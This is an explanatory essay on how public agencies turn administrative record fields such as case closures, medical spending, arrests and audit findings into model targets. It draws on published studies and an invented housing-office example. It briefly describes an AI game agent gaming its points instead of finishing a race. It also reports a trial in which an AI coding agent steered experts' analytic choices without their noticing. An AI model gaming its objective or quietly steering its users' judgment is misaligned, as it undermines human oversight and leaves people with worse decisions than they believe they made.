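# Administrative Record Fields as Hidden Objectives in Public Sector Models

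## How a record field becomes a model's objective

An administrative record is data that a public agency creates while doing its work, such as a case file, an arrest report or a hospital bill. Many agencies now train statistical models on these records to estimate how likely an event is for a given person or case. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in criminal justice, child abuse prevention, tax audits, fraud detection and the profiling of job seekers. The estimates help officials decide whom to investigate, detain, visit or support.

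To build such a model, someone has to choose which column of the records it will predict. Database designers call a column a field, and the whole set of fields, with their permitted values and the rules linking them, a schema. The field that a model predicts is its target field, and the values of that field in past cases are the model's labels. The agency usually wants to know or change something else, called the intended outcome. For example, a child welfare office cares about harm to children, but its database records foster care placements. The recorded quantity serves as a proxy for the intended outcome, and any systematic difference between the two is label bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the intended outcome as $Y^*$ and the recorded proxy as $Y$. It points out that officials reason about $Y^*$, while models target $Y$ because it is already in the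 data.

### Why agencies keep records

One reason a record field becomes a model's objective is financial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that much data collection in health care exists to support insurance billing. When a hospital wants to know who is sick but the model predicts the cost of care, they see this as a natural consequence of how institutions generate data, though a machine learning researcher may attribute it to naivety.

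Agencies also need proof. *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency* (Zimmerman, 1969) describes a public assistance office in the western United States whose decisions the state reviewed and applicants could appeal. Staff kept records with later questions in mind. Receptionists logged each visitor's name and business, with the date and time, because the office might one day need to show that the person had come in and how it had dealt with them. To show that she was eligible, an applicant mostly needed documents such as birth certificates, bank statements or medical records, but caseworkers accepted statements that made her ineligible without corroboration, on the theory that nobody lies against their own interest. One applicant, who could not find the citizenship papers that would have verified her age, handed over a piece of paper on which she had once copied out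 her birth date. The caseworkers laughed when they heard the story. The predictions of a model trained on this office's approvals and denials would reflect both applicants' need and whether they had kept their papers.

Managers also want records to show workload, including how many applications came in, how many files each caseworker carries and how many have dropped off the list. Thomas (1996), in *Statistics as Organizational Products*, calls administrative statistics a by-product of an organisation's daily work. He cites a group of British government statisticians who held that official figures on unemployment and homelessness monitor what the government does about these conditions, not the conditions themselves. In the early 1980s the British government adopted a similar principle as policy when it accepted a recommendation that it should collect information mainly for its own business.

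Statistical offices know the problem well. *On new data sources for the production of official statistics* (2020) *On new data sources for the production of official statistics* (2020)

 separates administrative data, which statisticians collect from public bodies, from survey data, which they collect by putting structured questions to the people or firms concerned. The two can differ severely, according to *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025), because statisticians define survey data for statistical purposes. The remedy there is to train a model on checked survey values and to feed it the administrative value as one input among several. The administrative figure is then evidence about the target. In a model that predicts arrests or closed cases, it is the target.

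### Fitting a function to a field

The usual way to build a predictive model is supervised learning. The developer takes $n$ past cases. For case $i$, $x_i$ holds what the agency knew at the start (age, address, earlier contacts) and $y_i$ holds the label. A computer then searches a family of functions $\mathcal F$ for the one whose predictions come closest to the labels on average:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

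Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Log loss is a common choice for a yes-or-no field. If the label is "yes", a predicted chance of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a predicted chance of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. With enough data and a flexible enough family, the function with the lowest average log loss is the frequency of "yes" among cases with the same characteristics, which Liu and colleagues write as $R(X)=P(Y=1\mid X)$. Agencies usually show staff this number as a risk score, often expressed as a rank or band.

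$Y^*$ does not appear in the formula, so the computation would run the same way if the column meant something quite different from what its name suggests. The standard check, a held-out test, does not catch the problem because it compares the model's predictions with the same column in records kept back from training. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that more data will not help either, since extra cases only bring the estimate closer to the frequency of the label.

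### Prediction and the selection rule

Fitting a field and pursuing it are separate steps, and it is easy to run them together. A model that estimates the chance of an arrest does nothing to bring arrests about. The agency supplies the second step, a rule that turns scores into action. The simplest rule, in Liu and colleagues' notation, is a threshold:

$$\pi(X)=\mathbb{I}[R(X)>t]$$

The agency acts on everyone whose score exceeds the threshold $t$. If it has the staff to investigate 5 per cent of cases, it sets $t$ so that 5 per cent of scores exceed $t$.

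The same prediction can be used in very different decision rules. When deciding whether to detain a defendant, some American courts use the estimated chance that the person will miss a court date. Liu and colleagues note that this estimate also guides supervised release, which can mean electronic tagging or counselling. The Austrian employment service sorted job seekers into three groups by their risk of long-term unemployment and gave priority to the middle group, so people at high risk got only limited access to its programmes.

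A prediction can also be useful under one decision rule but not another. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues discuss an example about hip and knee replacements from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors. A patient's predicted risk of dying in the following year helps identify who should not have the operation, since someone close to death will not live to enjoy the benefit. It is much less helpful for deciding who should go first, because patients with the same risk of death can gain very different amounts from surgery. So even if the outcome were recorded perfectly, the agency would still have to work out what rule to apply to the prediction.

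When the rule does select the highest values of a proxy, the cost is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Put the proxy and the intended outcome on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation $r$. A person with proxy value $y$ then has an expected outcome of $ry$. The top 5 per cent of the proxy starts at 1.645, and the average within it is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by 0.05:

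$$E[Y\mid Y>1.645]=\frac{0.103}{0.05}\approx 2.06,\qquad E[Y^*\mid Y>1.645]\approx 2.06\,r$$

With $r=0.5$, the selected people average 2.06 on the proxy but only 1.03 on the outcome. About one in four of them is in the top 5 per cent on the outcome. This is still much better than chance, which is one reason agencies find such systems useful and the shortfall is hard to notice.

In practice, the agency selects on a score because the proxy's value is not yet known. Suppose the score has correlation $q$ with the proxy and is related to the outcome only through the proxy. The average outcome among the selected then falls to $2.06\,qr$, which is 0.62 when $q=0.6$ and $r=0.5$. The agency can estimate $q$ well from a held-out test, but the test provides no information about $r$ because the database does not contain $Y^*$.

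### A housing office

The condition "only through the proxy" can fail badly. In an invented example, a city housing office receives 100 complaints about repairs. It closes 60 because the landlord made the repair and 30 because the tenant stopped replying, and 10 stay open. The status field has only two values, open and closed, and the office trains a model to predict "closed", which it takes to mean that the problem was solved. The label's base rate (how common it is) is 90 per cent, but the repair rate is 60 per cent.

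Now suppose that half the tenants have a steady phone number and half do not, and that the complaints divide as follows.

| Tenants (invented figures) | Repaired | Stopped replying | Still open | Share closed | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a steady number | 40 | 2 | 8 | 84% | 80% |
| 50 without one | 20 | 28 | 2 | 96% | 40% |

A model that minimises average loss gives the first group a score of 0.84 and the second a score of 0.96, and both scores accurately predict the field. If the office has time to take up 50 complaints early and picks those most likely to be closed, it picks complaints from tenants without a steady number. Because this ranking favours tenants who give up, the office gets 48 closures and 20 repairs at past rates. The other 50 complaints would have brought 42 closures and 40 repairs.

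Reversing the rule does not fix the problem. If the office sent a senior officer to complaints with low scores and left those with high scores in the ordinary queue, expecting them to resolve on their own, the tenants most likely to fall silent would get no extra help.

Across all 100 complaints, closure and repair have a positive correlation of about 0.41, so an analyst who checked only the overall correlation would consider closure a reasonable proxy for repair. But phone numbers predict the cases in which one happens without the other, and a more accurate model would detect more signals of this kind.

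### What sociologists found in the files

Every value the housing office entered was correct. Staff marked a file "closed" when they had no more work to do on it. Sociologists have argued since the 1960s that official records normally describe the work of offices, and describe the public only through that work.

In their 1963 work on crime figures, John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel separated the processes that produce behaviour from those that produce rates of behaviour. The djjr-courses course notes *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics* summarise their view that counting deviant acts is itself a social process and that the resulting rates are indices of what organisations do. On this view, a crime rate is good evidence about how police and courts identify and process people, regardless of how well it measures crime.

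Harold Garfinkel came to a similar view after a frustrating year with the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles. A German journal reprinted his 1967 chapter on the work as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000). To learn how the clinic chose whom to treat, his team went through 661 cases. The files gave the patient's sex in almost every case and age in 91 per cent, but occupation in only 39 per cent. Of 47 items on the dealings between applicants and staff, 20 had information in at most 30 per cent of cases. The team had to drop the number of missed appointments from its analysis.

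Garfinkel argued that the clinic had good reasons for keeping bad files. Staff wrote them so that the clinic could show, if asked, that it had treated the patient properly. He called this a contractual use of the record and contrasted it with an actuarial use, as in a ledger of instalment payments, where the terms are standard and anyone who knows the rules reads an entry the same way. Supervised learning treats every field as an actuarial entry, though only a small part of a clinic file makes sense when read that way. Garfinkel also noticed that a change in the clinic's policy, staff or procedures could change the meaning of a term on a form even when the wording stayed the same, so ten years of labels under one heading may not all record the same thing.

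Some events never reach the file. Egon Bittner, who worked at the same clinic, traced what happened to people who telephoned for help. In *The Settings and Procedure of the Study* (Bittner, 2013), reprinted from his 1961 dissertation, he estimated that about 20 per cent of calls were lost at the switchboard and at least another 20 per cent at the social worker's desk, where staff recorded only the calls they judged relevant. If a caller and a social worker never made contact, the call did not appear in the clinic's records. Bittner concluded that a researcher who relied on the records could reach no more than about 60 per cent of applicants. These are rough estimates from one clinic, but users of a modern database are no better able to see the people it never recorded.

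In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another, and that people rarely notice the categories they work with until something breaks down. They cite Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the standard diagnostic manual's terms to talk to each other and to their accounting departments, often without believing in them, so a diagnosis field in such a hospital is partly a billing field.

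Kitsuse and Cicourel studied rates as facts about organisations, and it hardly mattered to them whether the rates measured behaviour accurately. An agency that wants to prevent harm does have to care about accuracy. But it need not accept the strong version of the argument, that records contain information only about offices, because closure did carry some information about repair. Since $r$ depends on how an office works, the agency has to find out what $r$ is.

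### Goodhart, Campbell and misspecified objectives

So far nobody has changed their behaviour in response to the model. Two well-known maxims concern what happens when people do. In what is now called Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, held that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Many people know the law in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s, in what is known as Campbell's law, that the more weight decision makers put on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

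Suppose the housing office starts to judge its staff by closures. Some of them will close a file after one unanswered call, and the number of silent tenants will rise from 30 to 40. The office's reliance on the proxy has then lowered $r$. Both laws describe tendencies without giving a rate, so an agency cannot use them to predict how fast $r$ will fall. But the loss from $2.06$ to $2.06\,r$ is present from the first day, even if every caseworker carries on as before.

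Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, call a related problem objective misspecification. It occurs when the function a system optimises differs from what its designers want, so that the system can score higher while doing worse. In a standard example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the points in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race.

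A bureaucratic field resembles a badly specified reward because the system optimises the recorded quantity, and anyone who looks only at that quantity cannot see the shortfall. Stricter selection also widens the gap between proxy and outcome. With $r=0.5$, the average proxy exceeds the average outcome by 1.03 for the top 5 per cent and by 1.33 for the top 1 per cent. In this simple model the outcome still improves as selection tightens, whereas the boat never finished the race.

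The difference arises because the agent in the game acted, saw its score and tried something else, so it could discover a trick that nobody had thought of. A supervised model fits a fixed table of past cases and doesn't try out actions. In a public agency, the pursuit of the objective comes from the selection rule and the staff who work under it. The agency also produces the entries by which it judges its model. An arrest records something police did, a placement follows from the agency's earlier decisions, and a fraud finding exists only for someone the agency checked.

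The other difference is that nobody designed the field as a goal. The people who trained the boat chose its points as a stand-in for good racing. The points were a bad choice, but the people who chose them could watch the boat, see the mistake and explain what they had meant. Somebody set up the closure code so that finished files would drop off a list, and it worked. It became an objective when a developer named its column as the target in a training script, perhaps years later and without asking what closure was for. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that choosing a prediction target is often a policy decision, and that developers should not have to make it alone.

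## Who chooses the target field, and how much the choice matters

An agency could choose its target field in one meeting with the people who run the programme. But the choice can also result from a series of smaller decisions made for practical reasons, without anyone having to ask whether the field matches the programme's aim. Data scientists call this stage problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into three decisions: what to predict, which inputs the model may use, and which people or cases the model makes predictions about (the "prediction universe"). In one of its examples, a lender that cares about creditworthiness ends up predicting the chance of a missed loan payment.

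### From a policy aim to a column

Suppose the invented housing office gets 6,000 complaints a year, and its director wants fewer tenants to live with leaks and broken heating. No column records how many tenants do, so the developer finds three that come close. The first records prosecutions. The legal team brings about 12 a year, and each takes 18 months. The second records whether the landlord made the repair, which inspectors check in 300 homes a year. The third is the status field, which changes to "closed" for 5,400 complaints a year, usually within three months.

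The developer then rules out fields with too few positive cases. If the held-out test uses a fifth of one year's records, it will contain only two or three prosecutions, and a model that identifies them all may have done so by chance. Next, the developer rules out fields that take a long time to fill in. When an outcome takes 18 months to appear, the newest case a model can learn from is already 18 months old, and the office will wait another 18 months to find out whether the model works. The inspectors' findings are closest to what the director wants, but that field is blank for 95 per cent of complaints. The developer picks closure because every complaint has a status.

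These filters rule out useless models, such as one fitted to 12 prosecutions, but they also favour fields that a model can predict well, whatever the fields mean. With the correlations used earlier, $q=0.6$ between score and field and $r=0.5$ between field and outcome, using closure as the target gives an average outcome of $2.06\,qr=0.62$ among the selected cases. A field that is harder to predict but closer to the aim, with $q=0.4$ and $r=0.9$, gives 0.74. The developer can see only the values of $q$, and so drops the second field even though it gives the better average outcome.

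### Negotiating the problem

Very few people have watched teams make this choice from the inside. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months with a corporate data science team and followed a project on car loans. They concluded that the definition of a problem is "always negotiated and elastic", and that teams rarely settle it with explicit ethical considerations in mind. Earlier fieldwork by Passi and the information scientist Steven Jackson found that project managers, product designers and business analysts were as much a part of the work as data scientists.

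Guides for practitioners describe a more orderly process. In the most widely adopted one, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, a project starts with "business understanding": the team learns what the organisation wants and converts this into a prediction problem. Passi and Barocas object that the guide hardly explains the conversion. They also think the influence runs in both directions, because teams adjust the objective to suit the data and methods they have. In the housing office, a director who learns that the model predicts closure well may begin to describe the aim as resolving complaints faster. The aim then matches the field, without anyone having to acknowledge that it changed.

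Their clearest example of a target that embodies a policy choice comes from American college admissions. Some universities predict how strongly each applicant will respond to a discount, then spend scholarship money where it brings in the most tuition. One $20,000 scholarship would cover a poor student's full tuition for a year. If the university instead splits it into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, and the university takes in an extra $240,000 over four years. With a different target, such as the most diverse class that reaches a given graduation rate, the money would have gone to different students.

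Passi and Barocas argue that the question such a project asks is not final until someone has turned "good student" into something a computer can predict. When a project goes wrong, some commentators blame the administrators for asking a bad question, and others blame the technology for inviting that sort of question. Passi and Barocas find both explanations unhelpful, even in combination, because they leave out this step.

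A car-loan project in one company is weak evidence about public agencies, which must follow statutes and handle appeals as well as serve customers. Some agencies probably argue about ethics more than that team did. Still, the pressure that Passi and Barocas describe requires only a database built for another purpose, and public agencies have many of these.

### Buying the choice along with the software

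Many agencies have no data scientists. They buy a model, and the vendor has already picked the target or picks it while fitting the product to the agency's records. *Procurement as Policy* (2019), a law review article by the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, examines the consequences. According to a University of Chicago notice for a talk by Mulligan, also titled *Procurement as Policy* (2021), the article starts from the premise that machine learning systems often take over discretion that policymakers or front-line staff used to exercise.

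According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, Mulligan and Bamberger argue that American administrative law forbids agencies to make substantive decisions arbitrarily and requires them to reason transparently. If a system's design settles a question of policy, the agency owes the public that reasoning. In practice, agencies treat buying such a system as an ordinary government contract, so the reasoning never takes place. In one of the cases, sentencing software took account of a defendant's gender. The state showed little sign of having deliberated about how the software should use gender, and the evidence suggested that the vendor had decided.

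A target field can escape scrutiny in the same way, and a tender may make the problem worse by rewarding the firm that picks an easy target. Suppose the housing office asks bidders for a model that is right at least 85 per cent of the time on held-out records, but does not specify what the model should predict. A bidder who chooses closure can meet the requirement with a program that answers "closed" for every complaint, because 90 per cent of complaints close. A bidder who tries to predict repairs from the inspectors' 300 visits runs a real risk of failing.

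There is a case for letting vendors choose the target field. A firm that has fitted models for twenty housing offices may know more about the status field than any one of those offices, and a legal duty to choose does not give an agency without statisticians the expertise to choose well. Mulligan and Bamberger look for ways agencies could acquire technical expertise, and they recommend "contestable design", which exposes the settings that carry value judgments and lets people keep revising them. They would not demand this for every technology purchase, so an office could still buy a spreadsheet program without it.

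The remedy also depends on a formal purchase. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government? Start with Procurement* raises the problem of AI proposals that bypass a local government's usual process for inviting bids. In those cases, even good procurement questions may never be asked.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

A firm that sells one model to many customers needs a target that all of them record. American hospitals and insurers all keep billing records. Many also run programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses, and buy risk scores to decide who gets a place.

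*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and two colleagues, examined a widely used commercial score. Its maker had trained it on insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending, and had left race out of the inputs. The researchers obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for primary care patients at a large teaching hospital, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They could compare each score with the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and bills, which buyers of such tools seldom do.

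The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory measurements also showed worse blood pressure and less well controlled diabetes in Black patients than in White patients with the same score.

Zhang and Coston (2026) point out in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that the tool appeared well calibrated by race with respect to costs, meaning that Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have similar costs. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less because they had less access to care. So a sicker Black patient and a healthier White patient could have the same predicted spending, and the hospital would treat them as equally in need. Anyone who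 checked the tool's predictions against recorded costs, even separately for each race, would have found little wrong.

To see how much this affected the programme, Obermeyer's team simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with the sickest Black patients below it, one at a time, until another swap would not bring in a sicker person. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure depends on full knowledge of people's health, which no real model has.

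In a second exercise, closer to what a developer could do, the researchers trained three models of their own on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. They then compared the share of Black patients in the top 3 per cent under each model. The share was 14.1 per cent when the target was total spending and 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable spending, such as emergency visits. When the target was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7 per cent, almost double that under total spending.

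The count of chronic conditions is a record field too. Doctors can only diagnose patients they see, so people with poor access to care will have some illnesses that are missing from their records. If this happens more to Black patients, the real difference in illness at equal scores is larger than the measured one. The laboratory results help a little, but only for patients who had the tests.

The tool's maker repeated the analysis on a national set of about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined spending with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. The trial used past data and does not show how many hospitals later changed which patients they selected. In October 2019 New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary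 Optum sold the tool, and asked it to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it. Obermeyer's team also released a synthetic version of the hospital data, which other researchers still use, including Zhang and Coston, who gave it to language models in 2026 to test whether they estimate the right quantity.

### Two targets from one tax audit

The hospital had bills and diagnoses for its patients whether or not they entered the programme, so the researchers could examine what any other selection would have looked like. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, has less complete data. It learns that a return is wrong mostly by auditing it, and by 2016 it audited only about 0.5 per cent of individual returns. It chooses most of these because they look suspicious, so its ordinary audit records cannot show what a different model would have found among the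 returns it did not audit.

The IRS also audits some taxpayers at random through its National Research Program. Examiners check these returns line by line, and each return is weighted by the number of taxpayers it represents, so the results can be used to estimate figures for the whole population. For *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) obtained access to about 71,900 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 through a collaboration with the Treasury and the IRS.

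Each audit produces an adjustment $\delta$, the tax the person owed minus the tax they reported. The researchers made two target fields from it: $\delta$ itself, and a yes-or-no label that marks the return as wrong when $\delta$ exceeds $200. The IRS has used models with the second kind of target since the 1970s. Both targets come from the same examiner's work on the same return, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

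The team trained models on three quarters of the data, ranked the taxpayers in the remaining quarter and selected the top 0.644 per cent, which matches the average audit rate of those years. Nationally, that is about 1.1 million audits a year. Linear discriminant analysis is an old, simple method that approximates what the IRS has historically used. Random forests and gradient boosting are more flexible and combine many decision trees. The last column gives the overlap with an imaginary selector that knows exactly how much everyone owes.

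| Target and method | Tax found per year | Audits with no significant error | Overlap with perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return is wrong, linear discriminant | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | 9% |
| Return is wrong, random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 0% |
| Return is wrong, gradient boosting | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | 0% |
| Amount missing, random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | 23% |
| Amount missing, gradient boosting | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | 22% |
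| Perfect selector | $29.40 billion | 0% | 100% |

Changing only the random forest's target more than tripled the tax found per audit, from about $2,700 to about $9,100. It also changed who was selected. The model that predicted wrong returns selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and no one from the top fifth of earners. The model that predicted amounts selected more people at higher income levels, much as the perfect selector does.

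The reason is visible if the expected amount is split into two factors. Ignoring small errors and overpayments,

$$E[\delta\mid X]\approx \Pr(\delta>200\mid X)\times E[\delta\mid \delta>200,\,X]$$

A model that predicts whether a return is wrong estimates the chance of an error and ignores its size. Suppose a waiter has a 95 per cent chance of an error, worth $2,000 on average, and the owner of several companies has a 60 per cent chance of an error worth $40,000. The waiter ranks higher by chance of error, but the owner ranks far higher by expected amount, at $24,000 against $1,900. Black and colleagues also suggest that high earners' returns are harder to predict, so a model that selects returns with near-certain errors will tend to select those of lower earners.

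Among models with the yes-or-no target, the better predictors found less tax. The random forest was wrong about far fewer of its selections than the old linear method, yet it found half as much tax. A manager who compared the two only on how well they predicted that target would have replaced the old method and lost about $3 billion a year.

The researchers also tried to fix the yes-or-no model with standard fairness constraints, which force it to treat income groups alike in some respect. The tax found fell to between $0.53 billion and $2.75 billion, and the constrained models still picked too few of the highest earners. A simpler rule that audit rates must not fall as income rises reduced the tax found by only about $50 million, but left the overlap with the perfect selector at 1 per cent. Changing the target produced more revenue and greater fairness across incomes than any of these constraints.

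Targeting the amount missing would burden more people with audits that find no significant error. The random forest that predicts amounts would lead to about 262,000 such audits a year, compared with about 39,000 for the forest that predicts wrong returns. Whether the extra $7 billion justifies this burden is a political question. Deterrence may require the IRS to look for small errors as well as large ones.

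An agency that picks a good target may still end up with the old pattern because of its budget. The researchers estimate that an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind, and that the audits selected in the table by models that predict amounts would cost about $500 million a year, when the IRS was spending about $125 million. With a budget of $125 million and the same ranking, the random forest that predicts amounts found $2.2 billion, while the one that predicts wrong returns found $3.7 billion. If the IRS ranked returns by the tax recovered per dollar spent, it could collect far more, but nearly all the audits would fall on people with low incomes.

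The IRS can audit poor taxpayers cheaply partly because it chose to conduct the audits by letter and to treat a failure to reply as noncompliance. Many of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers made through the tax system. Black and colleagues cite a study of these postal audits in which up to 75 per cent ended in a finding of noncompliance because the person did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or the reply was insufficient. A model trained on such findings would partly learn to predict who does not respond to letters.

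Even in the random audits, examiners miss some of the evasion at the top of the income scale, so $\delta$ is too low for the people more likely to be selected under the second target. The advantage of predicting amounts may therefore be larger than the table shows. Black and colleagues also did not have the IRS's actual models, so their results concern what such models could do with these data.

### Race and the choice of error

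Hadi Elzayn, who worked on that study, later studied race with Evelyn Smith and other colleagues in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, a 2023 working paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. The IRS does not record race, so the team estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range is wide because estimates of race can only bound the true figure.

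The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so it could not have selected people for audit by race directly. Yet it audited Black taxpayers more often than others, and much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of selecting these claimants and found that the choice of objective had a large effect. If the IRS selected the claimants with the most underreported tax, it would not audit Black claimants at a higher rate. The rate for Black claimants tended to rise if the IRS tried to minimise the number of audits that find nothing, or focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all missing tax.

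Both objectives that raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers sound harmless. Avoiding pointless audits spares honest people trouble, and legislators often ask agencies to pursue improper payments. The disparity appears only when someone compares the resulting selection with another one, which requires knowing what audits would have found on returns the agency had no reason to suspect. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own initial work supported the finding that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates.

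### When an AI agent suggests the target

The person who picks a target may now be working with an AI agent that writes the code and recommends an approach. People usually assume that the expert still decides what to measure, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, with 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of programmes and treatments.

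*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which each participant spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. Participants had to estimate how much an advisory programme helped the cooperative's farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four choices, each with two defensible answers: whether to measure success as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which method of comparison to use, whether to cover all member farms or only those enrolled, and how to weight the farms. For each choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that answer, and participants did not know about the coin flip.

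Participants followed the agent in 86 per cent of these choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the choice of outcome measure, the trial's closest equivalent to a target field, Zhang and Coston report 92 per cent. Because a coin flip set the agent's preference, the participants' own views cannot explain the pattern. The share of participants who chose a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

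The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a less clear effect, shifting it by 17 points, which could have been chance ($p=0.069$). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. It seems that someone who influences the choice of outcome measure does not also need to argue about the conclusion.

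Afterwards, 77 per cent of participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A supervisor who read these explanations would have seen good reasons from a qualified analyst and had no cause to ask where the reasons came from.

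Some features of the trial probably made people more willing to follow the agent than they would be in an office. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, and both options were defensible, so nobody who followed it made a mistake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the participants knew the methods but not farming, that almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and that the team registered its plan only after the first 17 people had started. But a contractor who builds a model for a housing office is also likely to know the methods better than the subject. And participants who had already taken a position still switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed.

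Agents also have preferences when no coin flip assigns them a side. In a check without any instruction to take a side, the agent settled on the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many agencies ask the same agent which column to predict, they may all get the same answer, and there will be fewer independent opinions than agencies.

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents make the best case for every option, or ask for the person's view before giving their own. KIberblick recommends that people note their own preference before they write a prompt, and record which alternatives the agent raised and which they examined themselves. In the housing office, such a note would have listed the inspectors' 300 visits and the reason for rejecting them.

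## Arrests as the target: records of what police did

Courts and police forces have no equivalent of the random audits that let the tax researchers learn about people whom nobody suspected. Their databases record arrests, so a model meant to predict whether someone will commit another offence usually predicts whether the police will arrest them again. An arrest depends on what the person does, but also on where officers patrol, which crimes they pursue and whether witnesses talk to the police.

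### Offending and arrest in two districts

Let $O=1$ if a person with characteristics $x$ commits an offence in the period that the model covers, and $A=1$ if the database shows an arrest. Then

$$P(A=1\mid x)=P(O=1\mid x)\,P(A=1\mid O=1,x)+P(O=0\mid x)\,P(A=1\mid O=0,x)$$

The first term is the chance of an offence times the chance that it leads to an arrest. The second covers people the police arrest who committed no offence. A developer who has only arrest records can estimate the left-hand side but none of the factors on the right.

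In each of two hypothetical districts, 10 per cent of people on release commit an offence within a year. The police arrest 20 per cent of the offenders in the first district and 40 per cent in the second. If they arrest nobody else, the recorded rates are 2 and 4 per cent. A model given only a person's district will learn scores of 0.02 and 0.04, and both will match the arrest rates in held-out data. Anyone who reads the scores as a measure of danger will think people in the second district are twice as dangerous, though only the policing differs. A court that supervised everyone with a score above 0.03 would supervise everyone on release in the second district and none of the offenders in the first.

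The records would look the same if the police arrested 40 per cent of offenders everywhere and people in the first district offended half as often. More arrest data cannot show which account is true, though an analyst can test how much the scores would change under different assumptions about the share of offenders arrested. Dropping the district from the model's inputs does not necessarily help, since a person's earlier arrests contain much of the same information.

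Mistaken arrests make the label even less accurate. If police in the second district also arrest 1 per cent of the people who did nothing, the district's recorded rate rises from 4 to 4.9 per cent, and nearly a fifth of the people labelled positive are innocent.

### Models of people and models of places

Police forces have built two broad types of model, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview from the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Person-based models estimate who will offend, and place-based models forecast where crime will happen. The term "predictive policing" caught on in the late 2000s, when the Los Angeles police chief William Bratton began working with federal officials on forecasting.

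Recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant or prisoner will offend again, are the most common person-based models. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) describes how courts and parole boards across the United States use them. Judges consult them on bail and sometimes on sentencing. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60 per cent of the US population lives in places that use such tools before trial to predict a new crime or a missed court date.

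Police have also made lists of people. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel was on a "heat list" of about 400 people that the department had compiled from locations and arrest data. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media on a newer programme, in which US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then tell local police which drivers to pull over. The drivers are not suspected of any specific crime, but the government thinks they may be worth searching.

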